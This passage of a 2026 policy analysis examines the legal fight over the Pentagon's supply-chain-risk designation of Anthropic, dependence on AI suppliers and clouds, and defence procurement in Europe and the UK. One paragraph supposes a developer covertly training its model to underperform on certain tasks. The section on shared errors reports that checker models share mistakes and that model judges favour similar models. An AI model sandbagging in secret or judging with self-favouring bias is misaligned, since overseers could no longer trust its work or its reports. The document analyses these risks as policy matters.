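Both readings are possible. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018 after writing "an adversary" in 2010, which supports the majority by suggesting that it wanted a wider law. Henderson can point out that the majority's definition of "manipulate" covers nearly everything a software company does. If Congress had meant that, it would hardly have needed to list sabotage and malicious functions separately. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, adds that statements by members of Congress about the law's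 purpose also conflict with the majority's dictionary reading.

### Where the rulings conflict

The courts applied different statutes, so both could be right about what "supply-chain risk" means. Their answers to the constitutional questions are harder to reconcile.

Both agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy, but they disagreed about whether that advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which rests on timing. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and in that time the Pentagon gave it a contract and sought more business with it. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic only after the company rejected the clause.

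Lin noted that Anthropic's two limits had been in place for years without trouble, and that the threat of designation came only after the disagreement became public. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The government also told Lin that Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said. If that was the fear, signing the clause would not have removed it, so Anthropic's refusal to sign can't fully explain the designation.

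The D.C. Circuit and Lin also applied different legal tests. The D.C. Circuit required Anthropic to show that its speech had caused the exclusion. Lin asked whether speech was a substantial motive, and then required the government to prove that it would have done the same anyway. A supplier can win a case with mixed motives much more easily under her test.

The contract dispute is probably enough to explain why the Pentagon stopped using Claude. A buyer that considers a clause essential will normally drop a supplier that rejects it. But the dispute does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why a defence contractor should have to cut all commercial ties with Anthropic. Those measures look much more like punishment, and they are the ones that Lin's ruling blocks and the D.C. Circuit's does not revive.

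The courts also differed over notice. Anthropic learned of the designations on 4 March, after Hegseth had made them, and told the appeals court that it did not receive the underlying determination until 19 March (Anthropic, 2026). It then responded, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The D.C. Circuit held that this later exchange made any earlier failure harmless, because Anthropic had made its case and the Pentagon had rejected it.

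That is a weak safeguard for a supplier, because officials who have publicly announced a decision and called it final are unlikely to reverse it three months later. Lin cited a 2026 case in which the same appeals court held that Hesai, a Chinese company, should have had notice before the Pentagon labelled it a "Chinese military company". Anthropic, an American company with a Top Secret clearance, received notice only afterwards. The difference may depend on whether the Pentagon had an urgent reason to act. The D.C. Circuit accepted that it did in Anthropic's case, but Lin did not.

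On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even with no evidence of hostility or bad motive. In its petition, Anthropic also argues that the Pentagon skipped the notice Congress required and that the decision conflicts with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit rulings. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

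### The case for a strong power to exclude

The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, takes the Pentagon's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. It says that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. In its view, a supplier that can withhold a critical technology, or attach conditions to it, creates a risk to operations even if it never intends sabotage.

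This is a reasonable concern. A soldier whose software stops working is in the same danger whether the supplier acted from malice or from conscience. An AI developer also has a continuing influence on its product. The Pentagon can keep an artillery shell for decades, but it needs new versions of an AI model, and the developer decides how to train them.

The Pentagon can test each new version before installing it. Lin relied on this, and noted that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would fail. But tests can miss rare refusals, which might occur in the unusual situations the testers did not think of.

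However, every frontier developer, including OpenAI and Google, trains its models to refuse some requests and replaces them with new versions. Under the majority's definitions, they too "manipulate" their products in ways that could "deny" a function, so the definitions do little to separate a dangerous supplier from a safe one. In practice, that distinction depends on the secretary's judgement about whom to trust, and the D.C. Circuit deferred heavily to that judgement.

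The National Security Agency's reported use of Mythos makes the Pentagon's position harder to defend, because the agency is part of the Pentagon and the reports date from April, weeks after the designation. Amodei was also discussing Mythos with senior White House officials that month. Lin asked why the government would seek such work from a company it believed to be an intolerable risk.

The risk may depend on the task. If a model refuses to help find a software flaw, an analyst can try another tool, but a refusal during a strike could lead to deaths. That distinction would be sensible, but it supports a ban limited to certain systems, the kind of less intrusive measure that both statutes require officials to consider.

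### Does designation keep suppliers out?

The opposing argument is that if developers can lose much more than their Pentagon contracts by refusing a clause, cautious ones may decide not to sell to the Pentagon at all, and those that do sell may accept whatever terms they are offered. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's claim that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Henderson made a similar point about whichever company replaces Anthropic: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

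A simple calculation shows how much the form of exclusion could matter. Suppose a developer spends E on approval and integration and would earn a profit of M from Pentagon orders. If the Pentagon excludes it before placing any orders, it earns nothing from them and also loses D in profit from other customers. Entering is worthwhile only if the chance of exclusion is below

(M − E) / (M + D)

This example assumes that E is $10 million and that the developer keeps 20 cents of each dollar of orders as profit, as in the earlier example about contract ceilings. Anthropic predicted in its lawsuit that it would lose "multiple billions" in 2026 revenue. At that rate, losing $2 billion in revenue means losing $400 million in profit. The $100 million in the middle row is a guess at the cost of a designation that other customers ignore.

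| Form of exclusion | Profit lost elsewhere (D) | Highest acceptable chance, with $200m of orders | Highest acceptable chance, with $100m of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon stops buying | $0 | 75% | 50% |
| Designation that affects only Pentagon-related work | $100m | 21% | 8% |
| Designation that also drives away other customers | $400m | 7% | 2% |

A developer can tolerate a high chance of losing the Pentagon's business, but only a small chance of losing its other customers. It is even more cautious when the contract is smaller. So the risk that an exclusion will extend to other customers probably deters entry more than the Pentagon's ability to exclude a supplier from its own contracts.

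Developers that want to keep limits on surveillance also face a much greater risk of designation for their contract terms than those that will accept any lawful use. Over time, the market would lose the companies that want these limits. The Pentagon might still have several suppliers, but they would have the same usage terms and perhaps a similar willingness to raise problems.

The Pentagon would also lose useful information if suppliers became reluctant to discuss their products' weaknesses. Amodei was informing the customer about the product when he said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the government's actions could discourage this kind of professional debate. The Pentagon can rightly reply that, in principle, a supplier is free to warn about a weakness without insisting on a contractual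 limit. But Michael counted Anthropic's public statements against the company in his memo, so an engineer at another company might not want to rely on that distinction.

The majority's reading also creates a perverse incentive. Anthropic wrote its two limits into a contract where the Pentagon could see them and object. If an open limit can lead to designation just as a hidden one can, a developer that wants to prevent certain uses has less reason to disclose its limits. It could instead train the model to perform badly at those tasks without saying so. Henderson's reading would avoid this by protecting companies that are open about their limits.

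Eight companies signed agreements soon after the exclusion, so the evidence so far does not show that it has deterred suppliers. OpenAI also won some limits on surveillance after seeing what happened to Anthropic, which suggests that a supplier can still bargain if it does so quickly and without a public fight.

But those signatures are weak evidence against deterrence. The three frontier developers among the eight already had Pentagon contracts, so they had business to protect and could win a rival's work. Smaller companies that have never sold to the military are the most likely to stay away, and companies don't announce decisions not to bid. Trade associations for government contractors did tell the California court that their members feared similar treatment. However, they were supporting Anthropic in the lawsuit, and it is easier to say one is afraid than to give up a contract.

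Deterrence should be easier to measure in a few years. It would support the critics if a smaller share of AI start-ups sought facility clearances, or if new contracts all had the same usage terms. If developers with their own published limits kept entering the market, the critics would look too pessimistic.

### Changing the rules on designation

Congress has not changed either statute in response to the dispute, and an amendment in the House failed. The full D.C. Circuit could narrow section 4713 by adopting Henderson's reading. A new law would be clearer and would not depend on which judges hear the next case.

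The most direct reform would be to exclude openly disclosed contract terms from the definition of supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still refuse to buy from a company whose terms it disliked, and could still designate a company as a supply-chain risk if it hid a limit or broke its contract by withholding service. The drawback is that the exclusion would also cover a supplier that openly reserved the right to cut off service at any moment, which would endanger troops who already depended on it.

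Congress could create a milder power for that case. The Pentagon could then tell its contractors to stop using a product in specified systems because the supplier's terms don't meet its needs, without finding that the supplier is a security risk. This would have removed Claude from Maven as effectively as designation did. It should also do less damage to the supplier's other sales, since a bank, for example, has little reason to avoid software just because its terms don't suit the military.

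Some procedural changes would cost very little:

- The official who negotiates with a supplier should not write the assessment of its risk, as Michael did.
- The written finding should name at least one less intrusive measure, such as a ban limited to weapons systems, and explain why it would not work.
- An urgent exclusion should expire after 90 days unless the agency has heard the supplier's response and made a fresh decision.
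- The agency should publish guidance on the same day that tells contractors exactly which work the exclusion covers.
- Every designation should have a review date, so that a supplier that changes its terms or its management can return.

The guidance for contractors may be the most useful of these for competition. Much of the damage to Anthropic came from companies that were unsure what the exclusion covered, and Hegseth told them in his post it covered everything. The Pentagon could issue such guidance without a new law.

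More procedure would make exclusion slower, which matters when a supplier really is compromised. If the government learned that a foreign intelligence service had tampered with a model, it should not have to give 30 days' notice before switching the model off. Section 4713 already allows for such emergencies, and a 90-day limit on unreviewed exclusions would not change that. The limit would only stop officials from using the emergency procedure to exclude a supplier permanently over a contract dispute.

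None of these reforms would help much if the Pentagon still depended on one model. If it had had a backup model ready to take over in February 2026, it could have let the contract run out and moved the work to the backup, and it would have had less need to threaten Anthropic.

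## Shared clouds, chips and owners behind separate suppliers

A backup model helps only if it stays available when the main one is lost. In March 2026, weeks after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI signed a contract to sell its models to US defence agencies through AWS, for both classified and unclassified work. Reuters noted in its report on the deal that Claude had also reached classified systems through AWS. An outage at AWS could therefore still stop the Pentagon's work, even though it had changed developer.

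### What each of the eight companies provides

Michael said the May 2026 agreements gave the Pentagon "diversity of supply", according to Breaking Defense. But most of the eight companies could not replace one another because they sell different things.

| Company | Models | Cloud hosting | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Frontier | | |
| Google | Frontier | Yes | Its own TPUs |
| SpaceX | Frontier | Rents computing to other developers | |
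| Reflection | Open | | |
| NVIDIA | Open | | Its main business |
| AWS | Below the frontier | Yes | Its own Trainium chips |
| Microsoft | Below the frontier | Yes | Some of its own |
| Oracle | | Yes | |

If OpenAI withdrew, the Pentagon could turn to Google or SpaceX for another frontier model, and perhaps to an open model for easier tasks. Oracle could not replace OpenAI, but it might be able to replace AWS's cloud services if AWS failed. Google is the only one of the eight suppliers with a frontier model, a cloud and its own chips. It depends least on the others, and the Pentagon would lose the most if Google became unavailable.

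Failures also take effect at a different speed in each column. A cloud outage stops work within seconds. A developer that leaves may give months of notice. Installed chips keep running even if their maker stops selling them, so a chip shortage affects an agency only when it needs more capacity.

### Who hosts and funds whom

Microsoft received a 27% stake in OpenAI in October 2025, and OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to Neowin's *OpenAI goes multi-cloud as Microsoft agreement shifts to non-exclusive*. In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion at first and the rest once certain conditions were met. In return, OpenAI agreed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips. Two of the Pentagon's cloud suppliers therefore own part of the company that supplies its main replacement for Claude.

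Anthropic has even more ties to the companies that the Pentagon signed after excluding it. The stakes in the table are projections made just before Anthropic's flotation in November, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft and NVIDIA announced their investments in November 2025. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the minimum payments to the three clouds, and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) gives the SpaceX figure.

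| Company | Interest in Anthropic | What Anthropic has agreed to pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% | At least $110.0 billion by April 2036 |
| Google | 13.7% | At least $121.3 billion by July 2033 |
| Microsoft | Investment of up to $5 billion | At least $44.9 billion by June 2033 |
| NVIDIA | Investment of up to $10 billion | Pays indirectly, by renting NVIDIA chips from others |
| SpaceX | | Up to $120.5 billion, with an early exit |

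Five of the eight companies therefore own part of Anthropic or earn money from it. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in gains on its Anthropic holding in the first quarter of 2026, the same quarter the Pentagon excluded Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026).

Amazon and Google have little direct control through their shares, because the shares generally carry no votes and a company set up for Anthropic's founders was to hold 50.1% of the voting power. The commercial terms matter more. Anthropic owes the three cloud providers minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Google has promised up to $20 billion more in funding, but Zinner reports that Google can defer the part tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Cloud marketplaces also brought in about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic said the three providers "simultaneously serve as our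 investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

These obligations make a developer more vulnerable to losing customers. In *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, Kahn (2026) points out that many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, while much of its computing bill is fixed. If a government frightened those customers away, Anthropic would still owe the fixed payments. Its cloud providers would suffer too. Sean estimates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon equal about 19% of the AWS orders that Amazon had yet to deliver at the end of September. The danger looks remote so far, because Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% between the second and third quarters.

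Even a full map of the eight companies would miss some of this dependence. Broadcom, which is not one of them, leases chips to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion in notes instead of rent, at 9% interest in normal conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*).

### Counting suppliers layer by layer

The effective number of suppliers can differ from one layer to the next. Suppose that three models handle 70%, 20% and 10% of an agency's requests. The effective number of models is

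1 / (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²) = 1 / 0.54 ≈ 1.9

If all three models run on one cloud, the effective number of clouds is 1. Moving the smallest model to a second cloud raises the effective number only to about 1.2, because 90% of the requests still depend on the first. Moving the largest model instead raises it to about 1.7.

A shared cloud matters most for continuity of service. Suppose each model is unavailable 2% of the time because of its own faults, and each cloud 1% of the time. If all faults are independent, two models on separate clouds are both down for about 8 hours a year, compared with about 91 hours if they share a cloud. A second model on the same cloud does little against an outage of that cloud, but it still protects the agency if it loses a developer, as happened in February 2026.

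An agency would need four kinds of data to do this calculation properly:

- the share of requests or spending that goes to each model, separately for each classification level
- the cloud and data centre that run each model
- the integrator whose software sends the requests
- a rating of how much harm an outage would do to each task, so that a thousand job descriptions don't count for more than one warning of an attack.

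No government appears to publish all of this. US civilian agencies publish lists of their AI uses, but the lists don't give the volume of work, and the Pentagon and intelligence agencies don't have to take part. The Pentagon has released user totals for GenAI.mil but hasn't broken them down by model. The Senate committee's proposal to report each model's share of sessions would fill part of the gap for unclassified work, but it wouldn't cover the clouds the models run on. Most of the data should already exist in gateway records and cloud bills. The Pentagon could publish the effective number for each layer without naming a company or a mission.

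### Models that make the same mistakes

Two models can have different developers, clouds and owners and still give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy.

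Some of this correlation may come from test questions whose official answer is wrong, because good models will all give the same correct answer and be marked wrong. These questions could explain part of the link with accuracy, but probably not correlations this large.

Adding models does not help much either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For k models with an average correlation of r, the number of independent votes is

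k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine models this comes to 2.2, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise it above 2.6. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on about 9% of the pairs.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often produced a wrong answer because the models that failed usually chose the same wrong option.

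A gateway that chooses a model for each question can save an agency money, but the agency shouldn't expect it to make the answers much more accurate. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), so no method of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. In a separate test with 15 models, perfect choices would have gained 4.4 percentage points over the best single model, but Chen's automatic routers captured almost none of that gain.

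The research is most directly relevant to an agency that uses one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the models' error rates on false claims and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept 4%. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8%. Cutting the correlation to 0.26 brings this down to 8.2%, but cutting each model's error rate to 15% brings it down to 6.8%. A more accurate checker can therefore be worth more than one from a different company.

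Gorbett and colleagues found much the same in tests on 15 open-weight models from five families, reading each model's judgement from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When they read the same activity in another way, that share rose slightly.

They also propose a check that needs no answer key, which would suit classified work. The agency gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "the convoy has more than 50 vehicles" and "the convoy has 50 vehicles or fewer". If both models accept both claims, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one, so it gives a minimum count of shared errors.

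None of these studies used military tasks, and most used models that are now old or small. Still, they are a good reason not to count a second model's agreement as independent confirmation of a target. A human analyst, or a sensor that neither model relied on, would probably provide stronger confirmation. Shared errors matter much less when one model replaces another, because a replacement that fails on the same tasks does no extra harm and users already know which answers to check.

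### Rules for the layers underneath

US antitrust law bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Companies must notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of large deals in advance, and one of the two investigates. The Pentagon advises the investigating agency but cannot block a merger itself. It opposed Lockheed Martin's purchase of Northrop Grumman in 1998, and the companies abandoned the deal after the Justice Department sued. It supported the 2006 merger that created United Launch Alliance, and the FTC allowed that merger with conditions.

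Merger review misses many of the links described above. A cloud contract is not an acquisition, even when it lasts ten years and costs $110 billion. The duty to notify generally covers voting shares, so it may not apply to most of Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic. The agencies can still challenge such a stake if it harms competition, but they have to learn of it some other way. The Pentagon could help by asking each AI supplier to disclose its large investors, computing contracts and any terms that link the two.

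US procurement rules recognise three main conflicts of interest: a company may help write the requirements for a contract it wants to win, judge its own or a rival's work, or hold information that other bidders lack. A cloud company that hosts a rival's model could have the third kind of conflict, because its usage records might show which military tasks are growing. The rules don't automatically cover "other transaction" agreements, which the Pentagon has used for most of its frontier AI, so officials need to write equivalent terms into each one.

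Using a model as a judge can unintentionally introduce a similar bias. Goel and colleagues found that models gave higher marks to models that resembled them. One of Alibaba's Qwen models marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of those from Meta's Llama, although Llama was more accurate than the smaller Qwen model on a test with known answers (51% against 41%). An agency that compares bidders' models should not use one bidder's model as the judge.

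Exclusive hosting is the easiest problem for a buyer to foresee. OpenAI says it can now sell all its products through any cloud, although they will normally appear first on Microsoft's. But Amazon says AWS will be the only outside cloud company to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for managing teams of AI agents. An agency that builds its work on Frontier could be unable to move its agents to another company's cloud. The Pentagon could require any supplier of a critical service to show that the service can run on a second approved cloud.

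A general ban on exclusive deals would take away part of what investors pay for. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that the remaining $35 billion of Amazon's investment in OpenAI depends on the two companies' cloud agreement. A narrower rule would apply only to classified work and would not affect commercial deals.

The last tool is a duty to carry, which would require a cloud company to host rival models on the same terms as its own models or those of developers it has invested in. The FTC imposed a similar duty in defence when Northrop Grumman bought the rocket-motor maker Orbital ATK in 2018. Northrop had to keep supplying rival missile makers on fair terms and could not share their secrets with its own missile business.

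Cloud companies already have a commercial reason to carry popular models, and Claude was available on all three of the largest clouds by the end of 2025. A duty would matter more for small developers and when chips inside a classified data centre run short, so it should cover waiting times and access to chips as well as prices. The Pentagon could add these terms to its next joint cloud contract without waiting for Congress.

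### SpaceX as a test case

SpaceX holds the largest share of the military's most demanding launches and sells the military satellite links. It has also owned Grok since buying xAI in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Elon Musk controlled 85.1% of the votes in SpaceX as of May, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

If SpaceX refused a term in its AI contract, as Anthropic did, the Pentagon could replace Grok in Maven with ChatGPT. But it would still need SpaceX's rockets, so it would be much less free to punish the company. SpaceX therefore has more bargaining power over Grok's usage terms than its share of AI work would suggest. A dispute over one product could also spread to another. In June 2025, during a public quarrel with Trump, Musk said that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours.

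Merger review is poorly suited to this problem. Rockets and chatbots don't compete, so officials looking for overlapping products would have found little wrong with SpaceX's purchase of xAI. They can challenge a completed merger, but the Pentagon would have good reason to oppose anything that disrupted its main launch company. Separate contracts would probably help more. The Pentagon could require SpaceX to keep providing launches and satellite links during any dispute over AI, and refuse discounts for buying AI together with those services.

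SpaceX also has a commercial conflict, because it sells a rival model to Claude while renting Anthropic much of its computing capacity. Zinner reports that Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of that capacity, and that either company can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027. If the courts made Anthropic eligible again, SpaceX could weaken a competitor for Pentagon work by cancelling. But it would lose about $37 billion a year, roughly twice its 2025 revenue, so it is unlikely to cancel while it would struggle to find another customer at that price.

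A duty to carry could apply to satellites as well as clouds. Soldiers far from a base may reach an AI model through a SpaceX link, and the Pentagon could require SpaceX to give ChatGPT and Gemini the same priority as Grok. There is no public evidence that SpaceX has given Grok higher priority, and the company has launched satellites for Amazon, whose network competes with its own. The rule would be easy to adopt now and harder to negotiate after a dispute.

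### What large firms bring

The natural reply is that these companies are useful because of their size and integration. A classified data centre needs guards, cleared staff and years of investment before it earns anything. AWS, Microsoft, Google and Oracle can pay for that, but a start-up cannot. If every developer had to build its own classified data centre, the Pentagon would have fewer models to choose from. One well-defended cloud may also be safer than five weaker ones, since each additional site gives an attacker another way in.

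Integrated companies can also pay for models that an independent developer could not afford. In the first quarter of 2026, SpaceX put $7.72 billion of its $10.1 billion in capital spending into AI, even though its AI business lost $2.5 billion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Income from satellite links helped keep Grok competitive, and without it the Pentagon might have one fewer frontier developer. But SpaceX's cash fell from $24.75 billion to $15.85 billion in the same quarter, and continued heavy AI losses could leave less money for rockets.

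This reply is convincing about capital and secure hosting, but it is a weaker defence of exclusive deals, undisclosed stakes or a backup that shares a cloud with the main model. The Pentagon can accept the big companies' money and data centres and still favour a backup that shares less with its main supplier. If the main model were ChatGPT running on AWS, Gemini on Google's own cloud and chips would probably be a better backup than Claude on AWS, even if Claude were eligible and slightly more capable.

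## Buyers outside the United States

A US ally can buy one model from OpenAI and a backup from Google, run them on separate clouds, and still lose both in a day, because export law lets the US government stop either company from serving a foreign customer. In March 2025, while pressing Ukraine to negotiate with Russia, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to images from commercial American satellites for several days, and a second American supplier would not have helped.

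No country besides the United States and China has a developer close to the frontier. France comes nearest with Mistral, whose models trail the best American ones. Google DeepMind does much of its research in London, but it belongs to an American company. Each additional American supplier improves an allied government's bargaining position and protects it if one company fails, but offers little protection if the US government restricts access. A domestic supplier protects against that, but may leave the government dependent on a single company with a weaker product.

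Most public cases concern the software around the models, especially Palantir's Maven. A November 2026 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives*, cites government and military officials who think Europe has no exact equivalent to Palantir in scale or operational experience.

### European procurement law

EU countries normally have to open large public contracts to bidders from across the Union. As an exception, Article 346 of the EU's main treaty allows a member state to withhold information if disclosing it would harm its essential security interests. It also allows the state to take the measures it considers necessary to protect those interests in "the production of or trade in arms, munitions and war material".

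The EU's Court of Justice reads the second part narrowly. In a 2012 case about a turntable that the Finnish military wanted for electronic warfare simulations, it held that the exception applied only if the product itself had been designed or modified specifically for military purposes. A general-purpose language model would probably fail this test, even if soldiers used it, while targeting software would probably pass. The part about secret information could still cover a chatbot on a classified network. But in a 2018 case about passport printing, the court required Austria to show that a competitive tender could not have protected its secrets, and Austria failed to do so.

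Purchases outside the exception usually fall under the defence procurement directive of 2009, which covers military equipment and other sensitive purchases that involve classified information. Buyers may advertise a contract and then negotiate with selected bidders, and they can demand commitments on secrecy and continued supply. They can skip the competition if, for technical reasons, only one company can do the work, or if a crisis leaves no time. The directive does not cover contracts for intelligence activities or sales from one government to another.

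The directive also lets a buyer reject a company that it considers too unreliable to trust with the country's security, and the evidence can come from secret sources. This power resembles the US supply-chain-risk designation, but it affects only the company's bid for a contract, not its customers. Each member state can also decide whether to admit bidders from outside the EU. So a European ministry can usually avoid American suppliers lawfully without calling any of them a threat.

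The EU has just loosened these rules. The Brussels Times' *EU Parliament supports new defence readiness measures* (2026) reported Parliament's approval of a defence readiness package in September, and the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced on 9 October that member states had adopted it. According to CMS's *Simplified procurement rules for defence and security procurement* (2026), the European Commission originally proposed doubling the contract value at which the directive applies to goods and services, to €900,000, and member states then asked for even more flexibility.

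Higher thresholds save time on small purchases, but they can make it easier for a software supplier to win later contracts without competition. With a threshold of €900,000, a ministry could run an €800,000 trial of an AI tool without advertising it across the EU. If staff then built their work around the tool, the ministry could cite technical reasons for awarding a much larger contract directly to the same company.

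The package leaves open whether Europe should favour its own suppliers, and for now each country decides for itself. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Defence industry* reports that governments postponed the argument over a "European preference" until a later revision of the procurement directives.

### The UK Procurement Act

Britain replaced its EU-derived rules with the Procurement Act 2023, which took effect in February 2025. A public body can exempt a contract from the Act if it decides that national security requires this. Under the Act, it can also award a contract without competition, known as a direct award, on grounds that include the absence of any technical alternative.

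The Act also lets a public body exclude a supplier that threatens national security. UK Parliament's *Palantir* (2026) quotes a Foreign Office minister saying in November that his department decides such exclusions case by case. Ministers can go further and put the supplier on a public debarment list, but they can limit the ban to the kinds of contract where the threat arises. The supplier normally receives notice and then has eight working days to ask a court to suspend the decision. The Pentagon gave Anthropic neither advance warning nor a clearly limited ban, so the British procedure should frighten a supplier's other customers less. But ministers have barely used it so far, and no British court has tested it in a dispute over AI.

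### Britain's contract with Palantir

The UK Ministry of Defence signed a new agreement with Palantir on 30 December 2025. The ministry's earlier notice, *UK5* (2025), gives a value of £240.6 million for three years from April 2026, or about £80 million a year. MPs said this was roughly three times the value of the previous agreement, from 2022.

The ministry held no competition because, it said, its data analysis runs on an architecture that only Palantir can license and fully support. A new supplier would have to rebuild that architecture and get it approved again at each security level, and the ministry would have to retrain its staff. The Pentagon faced these same main switching costs when it removed Claude. In Britain they are also a legal argument for skipping competition, because the Act allows a direct award when changing supplier would cause "disproportionate technical difficulties".

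This rule is sensible for one contract but troubling over several, because each award makes the next easier to justify, as with American sole-source exceptions. The 2022 award also went ahead without competition. Empty City's *Land and Expand*, a legal commentary, concludes that the ministry must have relied on a test then in force, which required that no reasonable alternative existed and that the buyer had not caused the lack of competition by writing its requirements too narrowly. Legislation can't eliminate switching costs, but Parliament could require any ministry that uses this ground to publish a plan for reducing them before the contract ends.

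The agreement runs out on 31 March 2029. If a competition takes a year, and security approval for the new system then takes 12 to 18 months, as one American contractor expected for Claude's replacement, the ministry needs to start such a plan between September 2026 and March 2027.

The UK Ministry of Defence has not announced any such competition. In a debate in Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), two MPs asked Luke Pollard, the defence procurement minister, for his exit strategy from Palantir. He told the first that the ministry controls its data, and the second that it keeps all contracts "under constant review". He also pointed to Palantir's promise to invest £1.5 billion in the UK and to a scheme to mentor small British defence companies. The mentoring might eventually produce a rival to Palantir, but the company has little reason to help one develop.

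Pollard said the data stay in Britain on systems the ministry controls, and that Palantir can't change anything there without consent. Storing the data in Britain would offer weak protection by itself, because US courts can order American companies to hand over data they control anywhere in the world. But if only the ministry can reach the data, Palantir has nothing to hand over. The ministry would still need other software to use the data without Palantir.

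Outsiders cannot check what exit rights the Ministry of Defence has in its Palantir contract. British law requires departments to publish such a contract within 90 days or say why they are withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) found in November that the ministry had done neither, and an official blamed an "admin error". A shorter notice, the ministry's *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026), shows only that the ministry will measure Palantir's performance every three months, including the platform's availability and how quickly Palantir fixes problems.

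The same notice appears to class the agreement as a "qualifying defence contract". British law normally limits the price of such contracts to the supplier's reasonable costs plus a regulated profit, which partly substitutes for competing bids. This limit works better for a warship than for a software licence, because much of the cost of software is development that serves many customers, and there is no obvious way to decide how much of that cost Britain should pay.

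Palantir has also helped shape the rules. Amin and Geoghegan (2026), in *Revealed*, obtained documents showing that, around the time it won the new agreement, Palantir led a review of how the ministry buys software. The review urged the ministry to expand existing contracts without fresh competition, and the ministry rejected only one of its 35 recommendations outright. Some of the advice may be good, since slow purchasing also hurts small companies. But a supplier with a large existing contract gains the most from expanding contracts without competition, and the ministry should have asked a company without one to lead the review.

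The National Health Service negotiated a clearer way out, with a 2027 break clause in its £330 million Palantir contract (Constantin, *UK reviews its £330M NHS deal with Palantir*, 2026). MPs on the science and technology committee urged the government to use the clause and called Palantir's growing role an "unacceptable point of weakness" (UK Parliament, *MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The clause is of limited use unless a replacement is ready by then. The MPs also wanted a fully costed exit plan by the end of 2026, Computer Weekly reported. Amin cites reports that the government will instead extend the contract by at least two years.

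In September 2025, Google announced a separate £400 million contract to provide the ministry with a secure cloud. The contract gives Britain another large technology supplier, but Google is also American, and its cloud is not a second source for Palantir's software.

### France and Mistral

France is trying to build a national supplier at each layer. In January 2026, its armed forces ministry announced that it had awarded Mistral a framework agreement, a contract that sets terms for later orders. The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026) reports that the armed forces and related public bodies, such as the Atomic Energy Commission, can use the agreement. The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees it.

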